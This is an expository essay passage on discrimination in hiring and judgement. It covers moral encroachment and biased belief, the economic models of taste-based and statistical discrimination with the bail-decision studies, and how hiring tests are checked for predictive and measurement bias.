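Opponents of moral encroachment can agree that the recruiter did wrong but deny that moral considerations affect what it is rational to believe. On one reading of the Cosmos Club case, which Bolinger describes and rejects, the woman reasonably assumed that Franklin was an attendant, and her only mistake was acting on that assumption. Gardiner argues that we can assess such beliefs morally without accepting moral encroachment, but only if we consider the wider understanding they are part of. This view would distinguish an assessor who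 knows that women in some region have had fewer chances to train from one who thinks them naturally worse at engineering, even if both give the same low scores.

In hiring, the two sides are close. Before the work sample, 60 per cent is the correct estimate of Ruth's chance of failing, and Bolinger doesn't ask the recruiter to change it. Bolinger objects to his treating the question as settled, while someone who puts the fault in the act would object to his rejecting Ruth without looking further. Giving Ruth the work sample would correct both faults.

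The two sides differ more clearly when no action follows. In an example Gardiner takes from Basu, a waiter called Spencer reads that black diners tip less on average and predicts that Jamal, who is sitting in another waiter's section, will tip badly. Jamal does, but Spencer neither serves him nor treats him differently. People who think only acts can wrong others will find no complaint here, while Basu thinks the belief itself can wrong Jamal, partly because we shouldn't relate to people as objects to observe and predict. This reason is hard to apply to recruiters, whose work is largely predicting people, and it seems to count against the work sample too. Bolinger offers a possible answer in a variation on the club case. Franklin goes to a Halloween party dressed as an attendant, and a guest mistakes him for one. He has little to complain of, because he chose the costume and knew what it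 would suggest. Applicants likewise have some control over the evidence they give in a work sample, whereas Ruth has no control over her group's average.

Basu accepts that if moral encroachment requires more evidence for beliefs about disadvantaged groups, people can form beliefs about everyone else more easily, which also seems unfair. She suggests that moral stakes sometimes lower the standard instead, such as when people habitually disbelieve victims of sexual assault. But then somebody has to decide when the standard rises and when it falls, and she admits that people might manipulate it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* similarly argues that high stakes make beliefs based on some racial generalisations easier to justify. In *Structural Encroachment*, Barranco Lopez proposes that a person's own commitments and beliefs affect justification, but the moral facts of the situation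 don't. That avoids having to settle when moral stakes raise or lower the standard, but it seems to hold a recruiter who has never cared about treating applicants as individuals to a lower one.

Begby's objection is more serious. As McKenna reports it, even if the standard of evidence rises, the evidence could still be strong enough to meet it. If only 5 per cent of applicants from group B could do the job, Ruth would be 95 per cent likely to be unable to do it. Passing one work sample would raise her chance of being able to only 32 per cent, and passing a second would raise it to 81 per cent. Basu can say that Ruth deserves both work samples, but she can't also say that they cost the firm nothing. Moral encroachment removes the conflict between fairness and rational belief when the statistical evidence is weak, but in extreme cases it leaves a conflict between fairness and expense.

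### Can a biased thinker know something?

If some prejudiced beliefs are true, they might also amount to knowledge. Kelly considers three people who believe, correctly in his example, that pit bulls are dangerous. One is biased and believes it without evidence. Another is unbiased and would believe it only on compelling evidence. The third, like the first, has no evidence, but evolution has given him the belief because people who feared such animals tended to survive. Kelly argues that the third person, unlike the biased one, is not right by accident and can therefore know that pit bulls are dangerous.

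The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees, and imagines Truenorth, who has inherited a reliable sense of direction but doesn't know it. At a party, friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times, but nobody tells him so. The reviewer thinks Truenorth doesn't know that he is pointing north, because from his own point of view he is guessing.

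Both sides would say that a recruiter who has always looked down on group B, and would have done so whatever the trials showed, lacks knowledge, because his opinion matches the figures only by accident. They would probably agree about Ruth's recruiter too. He may know from good records that 40 per cent of group B can do the job, but he doesn't know that Ruth can't, since the same reasoning would mislead him about four applicants in ten. The dispute matters more for an interviewer with unusually good hunches. Kelly could credit her with knowledge if her success has the right sort of explanation, while the reviewer would want her to have some reason to trust her hunches. An employer would want such a reason too, and could get one by recording how her choices turn out.

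A bias can also help make a belief true. In *Bias doesn't always undermine truth*, Puddifoot imagines a young woman who wants to become a leading scientist. She knows that women face barriers in science, but she wants to believe that she is as likely to succeed as anyone else, so she dwells on a few famous women who did. Her confidence may lead her to try, which makes success more likely. Her chances may still be lower than a man's, in which case her belief is closer to the truth but still false.

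A recruiter's low opinion of someone can make itself true too. Gardiner mentions Mark Alfano's view that it is permissible to credit people with virtues without evidence, because the praise can help to make itself true, but not to do the same with vices. Since both kinds of judgement can make themselves true, the difference must be moral. A manager who hires Ruth but expects little of her might never train her, and find a year later that she can't do the job. His forecast would then be accurate because of how he treated her, so its accuracy couldn't justify the treatment.

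## How can dislike of a group be told from mistaken beliefs about it?

The recruiter who rejected Ruth relied on a true figure for her group. Two other recruiters might also have rejected her, one because he would rather not work with people from group B, and the other because he wrongly believed that hardly any of them could do the job. Ruth would get the same letter from all three. Economists have tried since the 1950s to work out which of these reasons lies behind such rejections.

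Economists call unequal treatment that comes from disliking or preferring a group taste-based discrimination, and unequal treatment based on beliefs about a group's average statistical discrimination. The word "statistical" suggests that the beliefs are correct, and for decades most economists assumed they were. This assumption makes it easy to name the cause of a gap in pay or hiring, but the named cause can be wrong.

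### A price on dislike

Gary Becker began the modern theory by treating prejudice as something people will pay to indulge. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, recalls using "discrimination coefficients" to bring race, gender and other personal characteristics into economists' account of what people want. Suppose an engineer from either group A or group B adds £30 an hour to a firm's income, but the owner dislikes group B, and employing one of its members feels to him like an extra cost of £4 an hour. He will pay an engineer from group A up to £30 but one from group B only up to £26. He knows that both add £30, so he is not mistaken about the group B engineer's ability.

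The owner's dislike costs him £3, which a rival who doesn't care which group an engineer belongs to can earn by hiring her at £27. Becker therefore measures discrimination by the profits or wages that people give up to avoid a group. Onuchic's survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reports Kenneth Arrow's criticism that such rivals should eventually take over the market and close the pay gap. Becker replies that this depends on how widely dislikes vary among employers and on how their firms produce things. He also thinks employees and customers are far more important sources of discrimination than employers. A firm whose customers avoid black car salesmen may lose money by hiring one, even if its owner has no dislike of black people.

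Some employers' dislike of a group can also lower the pay that other employers offer its members. Onuchic describes a 1995 model by Black in which looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire from group B, a worker from that group who turns down an offer can expect a longer wait for the next one, so she will accept lower pay. Employers who have nothing against the group therefore offer her less. An economist who saw only the wages these employers paid might wrongly conclude that they disliked group B or thought its members worse at the job.

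### Estimating a person from a group

In 1972, Edmund Phelps described an employer with no dislikes at all, who only wants to know how good each applicant is. The employer sees a score, which is the applicant's skill plus a random error, and knows the applicant's group. The best estimate combines the two:

estimate = (1 − *r*) × believed group average + *r* × individual score

Here *r* is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The firm in the earlier example used the same weight to shrink its interview scores, but here each score moves towards the average for the applicant's group. Let *V* be the variance of skill within the group and *E* the variance of the errors. If the employer gives the score a weight *w*, the mean squared error of the estimates is (1 − *w*)²*V* + *w*²*E*. The first term comes from ignoring real differences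 in skill, and the second from luck in the scores. The sum is smallest when *w* = *V* / (*V* + *E*), so the reliability is the best weight.

Suppose an applicant from A and one from B both score 60, and *r* is 0.5. If the employer believes that each group averages 50, he estimates both applicants at 55. If he believes that B averages 40 instead, he estimates the applicant from B at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. The 5-point gap would be the same whether or not he is right about B's average. It would also be the same if he believed that both groups average 50 but took five points off the applicant from B because he disliked her group.

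A gap can also arise when the groups have the same average but the scores are less reliable for one of them, as with the manager who found Indian résumés harder to read. Suppose both groups average 50, and *r* is 0.5 for A but 0.25 for B. If an applicant from each group scores 70, the estimates are 60 for A and 55 for B, so the applicant from B is rated lower. If both score 30, the estimates are 40 and 45, so the applicant from B is rated higher. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) argues that this isn't economic discrimination, because if each worker's pay equals the estimate, groups with the same average skill get the same average pay.

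Their argument works for those wages but not for a firm that hires only people above some cutoff. If skill averages 50 with a variance of 100 in both groups, and everything is normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 7 for A and 5 for B. A firm that hires only people with estimates above 60 will take about 8 per cent of A and 2 per cent of B. A firm that rejects only people with estimates below 40 will take about 92 per cent of A and 98 per cent of B. Poor information about a group therefore hurts its members when employers hire only the few best candidates, and helps them when employers reject only the few worst.

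### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the groups' skills as given, but Arrow pointed out that employers' beliefs can change those skills. Onuchic explains this with a 1993 model by Coate and Loury, in which workers decide whether to pay for training and firms see only an imperfect sign of who has been trained.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 10 per cent of people like training enough to do it anyway, 50 per cent will train if it raises their chance of a job by 50 percentage points, and 40 per cent never will. Firms use a test that 90 per cent of trained people and 40 per cent of untrained people pass. They hire anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

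If firms expect 60 per cent of group A to be trained, a person from A who passes the hiring test has a 77 per cent chance of being trained, so firms hire everyone who passes. Training raises a person's chance of passing, and so of being hired, from 40 to 90 per cent, so 60 per cent of the group train. If firms expect only 10 per cent of group B to be trained, a person from B who passes has a 20 per cent chance of being trained, so firms hire nobody from B. Training then doesn't help anyone in B get a job, so only the 10 per cent who like it train. Both beliefs are accurate, even though the groups started with the same abilities and tastes.

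In Coate and Loury's model, firms and workers would both be better off if firms expected more of group B and its members responded by training. A single firm can't bring this about by raising its own expectations, because workers decide whether to train based on the whole market. An accurate belief can therefore help keep a group behind, much as the manager who never trained Ruth would have made his own low forecast come true.

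### Checking decisions against results

Researchers often try to infer the cause of a gap from how decisions turn out. Studies of American mortgage lending typically found that banks rejected black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes and credit records. Becker objects that the researchers should have checked whether loans to black borrowers were more profitable. A bank that discriminates against black applicants will accept a barely profitable white applicant and reject a black applicant with the same prospects, so the loans it does make to black borrowers should be more profitable. By the same reasoning, if a firm's staff from group B outperform those from group A, the firm has probably held B to a higher standard.

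This outcome test can go wrong because the average performance of a group's hires depends on everyone above the hiring threshold, not only those close to it. Suppose group A has 100 applicants with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in a job and 100 with a 55 per cent chance, while group B has 100 with a 70 per cent chance and 100 with a 55 per cent chance. An unbiased employer hires anyone with a chance above 50 per cent. A biased one uses the same threshold for A but requires more than 65 per cent from B.

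| Employer | Success rate of hires from A | Success rate of hires from B | Least promising hire from A | Least promising hire from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 72.5% | 62.5% | 55% | 55% |
| Partial towards A | 72.5% | 70% | 55% | 70% |

In both rows, hires from A succeed more often than hires from B, so the outcome test suggests that both employers favour B. In fact, the even-handed employer favours neither group, and the partial one favours A, since he turned away 100 people from B who were as likely to succeed as 100 people he hired from A. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Comparing the least promising hires from each group, the marginal cases, gives the right answer for both employers, but an outsider usually can't tell who they were.

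### The bail judges

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) studies marginal cases in the courts of Miami and Philadelphia, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Black defendants in the data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to put up money for their release. Some judges release more people than others, and the courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see a similar range of defendants.

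Suppose the strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants, 12 of whom commit misconduct before trial, and the lenient judge releases 70, of whom 15 do. Suppose also that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. The lenient judge's ten extra releases then lead to three extra cases, a misconduct rate of 30 per cent among these marginal defendants. If the figures for black defendants are 12 cases from 60 releases and 14 from 70, the marginal rate is 20 per cent, and these judges would be accepting more risk from white defendants than from black ones.

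The real data showed bias against black defendants, and substantially more among inexperienced and part-time judges. In a 2017 working paper, Arnold and colleagues also reported that both black and white judges were biased against black defendants. They argued that the judges were making "racially biased prediction errors" rather than being prejudiced as such. In the published article, they claimed only suggestive evidence that judges relied on inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerated the danger of releasing black defendants.

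That caution seems right. A mistaken belief fits the finding about experience, since a judge who sees many released defendants has a chance to learn how they behave. But working with black defendants might also reduce a dislike of them, and a judge can believe a stereotype about his own group, or even dislike it. Comparing marginal defendants can't show which explanation is right. In a later correction, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) say they call a judge racially biased if accurate statistical discrimination alone cannot explain her decisions. This covers both a judge who sets a higher bar for black defendants and one who overestimates their risk.

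The outcome test also misses accurate statistical discrimination. A judge who correctly estimates every defendant's risk, partly from race, and applies the same risk threshold to everyone will pass, because the marginal defendants in both groups will be equally risky. Yet she may release a white defendant and detain a black one who poses the same danger, because she can't observe individual risk perfectly and uses race to help estimate it. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions. They found evidence that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contribute to that impact. An earlier version of the paper concludes that outcome tests can't rule out every possible violation of American anti-discrimination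 law.

### Why economists ignored mistakes

Aigner and Cain argued in 1977 that economists shouldn't explain discrimination by employers' mistaken beliefs. An employer who wrongly thinks group B less able overpays group A, so he should lose out to competitors, just as an employer who dislikes B does. They found mistakes an even less plausible explanation than dislike, because an employer who acts on dislike at least gets some satisfaction from it.

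Aigner and Cain add in a footnote that a gap between what employers expect of workers and what workers deliver is analytically equivalent to a taste for discrimination. If an employer underrates an applicant from group B by five points, he makes her the same offer as he would if he judged her correctly but disliked her group enough to discount her score by five points. Aigner and Cain used this to argue that competition would remove both, but it also means that nobody can distinguish the two by looking only at the offers.

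Their argument from competition works only if employers find out that they are wrong. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which this depends on the job. In research, most news about a worker is good, such as a published paper. A firm that slightly prefers one researcher tries him first, and if no success arrives, it soon gives the other an equal chance. For night guards or airline pilots, most news is bad. A firm that slightly prefers one pilot keeps him until he has a mishap, and if he never does, it never tries the other. A small initial difference can then separate two careers for good, and if the firm was mistaken in thinking the other pilot slightly worse, it won't find out.

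Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that researchers who ignore mistaken beliefs about groups misidentify the cause of discrimination. A 2021 revision of the paper gives two reasons why these beliefs arise. One is that people exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group, so someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states may think most Floridians are old. The other is that people lack information. For example, an employer may know the average skill of two groups but not know that only the strongest members of one group apply to her firm.

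They also reviewed 105 empirical papers testing for discrimination, published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination against at least one group. Sixty-five discussed whether it came from taste or belief, and 49 tested which it was. Only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be wrong, and seven, or 6.7 per cent, tested for this. Other journals might give different figures, but the neglect seems unlikely to be chance, since nearly half the papers were trying to identify the cause.

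### One gap, many causes

Their model has an employer who hires anyone whose estimated skill reaches a bar. If *r* is 0.5, the formula above means that an applicant needs a score of twice the bar minus the believed average of her group. An employer who sets a bar of 55 and believes that group A averages 50 therefore requires a score of 60 from applicants in A. If he requires 70 from applicants in group B, he may be using the same bar and believe that B averages 40. He may instead believe that B averages 50 but set its bar at 60 out of dislike, or believe that B averages 45 and set its bar at 57.5. Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an "isodiscrimination curve". Researchers who send employers matching fake applications under different names can at best work out which curve an employer is on, not where he is on it.

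A researcher can use the groups' true averages to identify dislike only if the employer knows them too. Suppose both groups average 50 and the employer wrongly believes that B averages 40. A researcher who assumes that these beliefs are accurate will find no difference in skill to explain why the employer demands a higher score from B, and will attribute the demand entirely to dislike. Conversely, if B averages 40 but the employer believes it averages 50, he may treat the two groups alike and appear to favour B. True averages can still rule out the explanation that the employer has accurate beliefs and no preference, if his decisions don't fit it.

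Bohren and colleagues propose that researchers ask employers what they believe, give them more evidence of the same kind about each applicant, or tell them the true group averages. Extra evidence helps because employers then put less weight on the group average, while any dislike stays the same. In the example, averaging four interviews instead of using one raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows how much more the employer values an applicant from A than one from B when both average 60 in their interviews. Group A averages 50 throughout, and the employer knows it.

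| Cause of the gap | True average of B | Believed average of B | Gap after one interview | Gap after four interviews | Gap after one interview, once the employer accepts the true averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 40 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| False belief | 50 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dislike | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding more interviews can separate an employer's dislike of a group from their beliefs about it, but checking whether those beliefs are true requires comparing them with the facts. The added evidence must also be of the same kind as the evidence employers already have. If researchers added a test score to an interview, employers might think the test more informative about one group than the other, and researchers could no longer tell from the change in the gap between the groups how much of it was due to dislike.

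### Paying for correct answers

Bohren and colleagues tried two of these methods in an online experiment. They paid 589 people, 392 in the United States and 197 in India, to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers, each viewing 20 workers' profiles and offering each worker a wage. The profiles listed age, gender, country and details such as a favourite film and a preference for coffee or tea. They did not include scores, but the employers knew that the average score was 36.95.

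The researchers picked one of the workers and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was higher, he hired the worker at that price and earned a cent for each of her correct answers. The offer decided whether he hired her but not what he paid, so his best strategy was to offer exactly what he thought she was worth. A cent of wages therefore corresponds to one correct answer.

After the offers, the employers estimated the average scores of different groups. The figures below show the first group's lead over the second in offers, actual scores and employers' estimates.

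| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |

The Americans did slightly better than the Indians, though the difference could have been chance. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would conclude that they liked Indians enough to pay them 2.79 cents more than their scores justified. But the employers expected Indians to score 2.72 points higher and paid them only 2.14 cents more, so the apparent favouritism came from a false belief, and if anything they underpaid Indians by 0.58 cents relative to what they expected. For gender, the usual method would suggest a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, because men outscored women by much more than they outearned them. Accounting for the employers' beliefs reduces that to 0.84 cents.

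Bohren and colleagues doubt that even this remainder reflects a dislike of men. Employers may have narrowed the gap because they thought it fair to pay people similar amounts. The method classifies any departure from what employers' beliefs would predict as "preference", so it can fail to distinguish hostility from a sense of fairness.

Employers might also have invented beliefs to excuse their offers, since the researchers asked about the beliefs afterwards. To check, the researchers promised half of the employers a large reward for accurate estimates, and these employers gave almost the same answers as the rest. However, individual employers' estimates for a group correlated only weakly with their offers to it (between 0.10 and 0.15). False beliefs can account for the average gap in offers to Indians and Americans, but much about any one employer's offers remains unexplained.

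### What information can change

The employers then saw each group's true average score and made offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. An employer who fully believed the figures and had no preference would have paid Indians no premium, so what remained may reflect a liking for Indian workers, distrust of the figures or a habit formed over the first 20 offers. The researchers didn't ask about beliefs again, so they can't tell which.

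The gap against women widened from 1.05 cents to about 1.69. This change was only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but it was larger and clearer when the researchers accounted for the other characteristics. The formula predicts this widening because the employers had underestimated how far men were ahead. Correcting their beliefs made their offers more accurate but less equal. Whether better information reduces discrimination therefore depends on which way the beliefs are wrong.

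Bohren and colleagues use people's responses to information to separate honest mistakes from beliefs that hide hostility, reasoning that people who need to think badly of a group won't be moved by evidence. Fricker takes a similar view of Solomon. By her definition, an employer who keeps a false belief about Americans after reading reliable figures is prejudiced, even if he bears them no ill will, while one who gives it up was only mistaken.

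Information helps little in the other cases. An employer who dislikes group B may already know that its members are as good as anyone else. Bohren and colleagues suggest that more contact between groups may reduce disparities if hostility is the cause, but will do little if people are following a social rule or a principle. An employer whose belief is accurate learns nothing new from the figures, and Basu and Gendler disagree about whether it is morally acceptable for him to use them to reject Ruth. In Arrow's case, information could even do harm, because employers would have confirmation that few members of group B had trained but would not learn that their own hiring was the reason.

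Mistaken beliefs and preferences can also cancel out for a time. Bohren and colleagues imagine an employer who exaggerates the difference between two groups but favours the disadvantaged one when filling junior posts. His hiring could look exactly like that of someone with accurate beliefs and no preference. But if he no longer favours the group when he promotes people, his false belief will hold its members back, and an audit of his junior hiring would not have revealed that belief.

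All of this depends on measuring performance accurately. Bohren and colleagues mention research finding that minority pitchers in baseball correctly expect umpires to discriminate against them and change how they play, which lowers their measured performance. A team that told its scouts the "true" average for these pitchers would be presenting the effect of the umpires' bias as a fact about the players.

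## When does a hiring test misjudge a group?

Employers who test applicants also rely on performance records that may be distorted, like those of the baseball pitchers. In employment testing, bias is a kind of error. A test has predictive bias if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts a criterion, such as a supervisor's rating, for members of a group. It has measurement bias if equally able members of different groups tend to get different scores. Neither kind requires prejudice in the people who wrote the test, and a test can have one without the other.

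### Comparing the groups' lines

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether common tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) credits the first quantitative measure of test bias to Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service. In *Test Bias* (1966), Cleary called a test biased for a subgroup if, when it predicts the criterion it was designed for, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". The best-known version of the definition, from 1968, measures these errors from a common regression line.

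A regression line is the straight line that best fits a plot of people's later performance against their test scores. Suppose a firm tests engineers before hiring them and measures their performance out of 100 a year later. In group A, average performance is 20 + 0.6 × score. In group B, it is 25 + 0.6 × score. The firm has employed few people from B, so it uses A's line for everybody.

| Test score | Predicted performance, from A's line | Average performance in B | Error for B |
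|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| 60 | 56 | 61 | −5 |
| 70 | 62 | 67 | −5 |

The predictions for B are five points too low at every score. If the firm hires people it expects to reach 60, it will require a test score of 67, although 59 would be enough for someone from B. It will reject everyone in B who scores between 59 and 66, and most of them would have done better than the weakest people it hires from A. The firm may have misread B's scores without having anything against the group.

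A common line fitted to both groups would be wrong for both, but more so for the smaller one, which has less influence on the line. If four fifths of the staff come from A and the groups have the same spread of scores, the common line is 21 + 0.6 × score, which is one point too high for A and four points too low for B.

Lines can also differ in slope. If B's line were 38 + 0.3 × score, it would cross A's at a score of 60. A's line would then predict six points too little for someone from B who scored 40, and six points too much for someone from B who scored 80. The average error for B could be zero even though most of the predictions were wrong. To look for both kinds of difference, researchers usually fit a single equation:

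performance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × group + *b*₃ × score × group

Here "group" is 0 for A and 1 for B. With the parallel lines, *b*₂ is 5 and *b*₃ is 0. With the crossing lines, *b*₂ is 18 and *b*₃ is −0.3. If both are zero, one line fits everybody and the test has no predictive bias.

A difference in average scores doesn't show predictive bias. If group B averages ten points less than group A on the test and six points less on job performance, one line with a slope of 0.6 can predict performance from test scores for both groups. The National Council on Measurement in Education's statement *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025) compares criticising tests for reflecting unequal schooling and incomes to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". The comparison assumes that the test works, which somebody has to check for each test and each use.

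### What researchers have found

Cleary used the SAT, an American college admission test, to predict the grades of black and white students at three integrated colleges. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, she identified the black students from an admissions office's records, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. At the two colleges in the east, she found no significant difference between the lines predicting each group's grades. At the one in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. By her definition, the test was slightly biased in their favour there.

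Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades more generally. For jobs, *Study Explodes Employment Test Myths* reported that six years of research by ETS and the US Civil Service Commission had found that carefully selected written tests predicted performance fairly for different ethnic groups. By then, studies usually found overprediction or no bias. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) reviews the dispute that followed. In 2010, Aguinis and colleagues simulated almost 16 billion samples of test takers and concluded that the usual method of testing for bias was itself biased. It tended to miss differences in slope between groups, and to find overprediction for minority groups where there might be none.

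Mattern and Patterson, who worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, responded in 2013 with data on more than 475,000 students. They too found that the SAT consistently overpredicted black students' grades. Aguinis and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the size and kind of bias varied between colleges, even after they allowed for differences such as sample size. A college that relied on the national pattern could therefore be wrong about its own students.

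The evidence on Hispanic job applicants is less settled. It depends on the gap between the groups' average test scores, the gap in their average job performance, and the test's validity, which here means the correlation between scores and performance. If we measure both gaps in standard deviations and assume the groups' lines have the same slope, then:

underprediction = (validity × test gap) − performance gap

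Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by 0.8 standard deviations, and the test's validity, its correlation with job performance, is 0.5. The test then predicts a performance gap of 0.4 standard deviations. If the real gap is 0.2, the test underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.2. If the real gap is 0.5, it overpredicts that group's performance by 0.1. A modest change in any of the three figures can reverse the conclusion.

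In *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants* (2019), Berry and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found that cognitive tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Berry tested this result again with Sackett and Zhang in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2023). They found 119 studies of one test battery that supplied all three figures needed for the comparison, and concluded that the tests overpredict Hispanic performance, depending on how researchers correct the data.

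Researchers disagree about whether to correct for range restriction. Firms hire partly on ability, which screens out the weakest applicants, so the test gap between groups may be narrower among employees than among applicants. Sackett and colleagues left their observed test gap of 0.76 uncorrected, partly because about 83 per cent of their studies had tested people already in the job. Oh and colleagues objected that some restriction must have occurred unless the firms hired at random or their other selection methods were unrelated to the test. A correction that widened the gap would push the result back towards underprediction. Sackett and colleagues replied that the applicant data needed for a correction usually don't exist.

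Aguinis and Culpepper have also compared three models of college grades, one with a single line for everybody, one with parallel lines and one that allows different slopes. They used the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well but penalises each extra coefficient. The model with different slopes did best in all 247 samples of black and white students and all 264 samples of Latino and white students. This shows that the groups' lines differ, but not whether the differences are large enough to matter to an applicant. Dahlke and Sackett measured the size of the differences and concluded in 2022 that predictive bias is small and usually consists of overprediction for minority groups, which could be true even if the lines differ.

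### How an unreliable test produces overprediction

A test that measures everyone in the same way can still overpredict one group's job performance, because its scores contain some luck. Suppose an applicant's job performance equals her true score, which is the average she would get if she took the test many times. True scores average 60 in group A and 50 in group B. The test's reliability is 0.8 in both groups, so a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is luck. One applicant from each group scores 55.

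Phelps's formula for estimating a person from a score and a group average gives their expected performance:

group A: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56

group B: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54

The applicant from A scored below her group's average, so she was probably a little unlucky, while the one from B scored above hers and was probably a little lucky. A firm that uses A's line for everybody will overpredict for B by two points at every score. If the groups are the same size and their scores have the same spread, a common line predicts 55 for both applicants, one point too low for the one from A and one point too high for the one from B.

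| Reliability | Expected performance in A after a score of 55 | Expected performance in B after a score of 55 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5 |

With performance and true scores on the same scale, the gap equals the unreliable share of the score multiplied by the difference between the group averages. By Cleary's definition, this test is biased in favour of B. But people in either group with a true score of 55 get 55 on average, so the test has no measurement bias. As with the shrunken interview scores, the verdict depends on whether the firm compares people with the same score or people of the same merit.

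Unreliability can't explain every finding of overprediction. Aguinis and Culpepper show algebraically that the lines can also separate because of things that affect performance but that the test leaves out, such as tutoring, advice and the difficulty of students' courses. If a firm gives new engineers from group B less help than those from group A, the engineers from B will do worse than their scores predicted. The test overpredicts their performance because of how the firm trains them. Extra help for B would have the opposite effect. Reliability can also differ between groups, and a less reliable test gives a flatter line. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest that this can happen when a test reflects the teaching and assumptions of one culture more than another.

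### Questions that work differently for equally able people

Errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the test with a reliability of 0.8 includes some confusingly worded questions that lower every group B member's score by 2.5 points. B's average score falls to 47.5, although its true average is 50. Someone from B who scores 55 is now 7.5 points above the group's average score, so her expected performance is 50 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 56, the same as for someone from A who scores 55. The two lines coincide and the test passes Cleary's check, even though it marks down every member of B.

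Testers have to look at the questions themselves to find this fault. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American profession's main guide, described test bias as deficiencies in a test, or in how people use it, that give scores different meanings for members of different groups. For single questions, Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Scheuneman's 1979 definition, which counts a question as unbiased if people with the same ability in the area being measured have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their group. A question that fails this condition shows differential item functioning, where "item" means a test question.

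It is hard to identify people with the same ability, so testers usually match them by total test score. Suppose 200 people from each of groups A and B take a test. In A, 100 score low and 100 score high, while in B, 140 score low and 60 score high. The table shows how many people answered each of two questions correctly.

| Question | Low totals, A | Low totals, B | High totals, A | High totals, B | Everyone in A | Everyone in B |
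|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 80% | 67% | 60% | 37.5% |

Group B does worse on both questions, but on question 1 this is only because more of its members have low totals. On question 2, B does worse than A even among people with similar totals. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a common method, measures this difference by sorting people into bands by total score and comparing the groups' odds of a correct answer within each band. On question 2, the odds among people with low totals are 40 to 60 in A and 35 to 105 in B, so they are twice as high in A. They are also twice as high among people with high totals, at 80 to 20 against 40 to 20. Combining the bands gives an odds ratio of 2 for question 2 and 1 for question 1. Another method, logistic regression, predicts the chance of a correct answer from the total score and then checks whether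 adding the person's group improves the prediction.

Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* describes such a difference as necessary but not sufficient for a question to be biased. Question 2 might ask about loading a pallet safely, which more people in group A have done before. If the job involves loading pallets, the question measures something relevant, and the employer may want to keep it. If the question is about arithmetic and only uses pallets as an example, it penalises people for being unfamiliar with pallets, which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The statistics are the same in both cases, so someone who knows the job has to read the question to tell them apart.

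Matching people by total score can find a few bad questions in a sound test, but it can't show that the test as a whole is sound. If every question were slightly harder for members of B than for equally able members of A, the totals for B would be too low. Testers would then be comparing people from B with less able people from A, and no question would stand out. Comparing scores with job performance might reveal this fault, unless unreliability hid it.

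### Bias and fairness in the professional standards

Three American associations, representing educational researchers, psychologists and educational measurement specialists, publish the *Standards*. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee that will revise it. Psychologists who work on hiring also use the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) updated to agree with the 2014 *Standards*.

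Both documents treat predictive bias as a question about data, so two analysts with the same records should be able to agree on whether it exists. The *Principles* define it as "systematic under- or overprediction of criterion performance" for groups that differ in characteristics irrelevant to that performance. A difference between groups in either the slope or the intercept of the regression line counts as bias.

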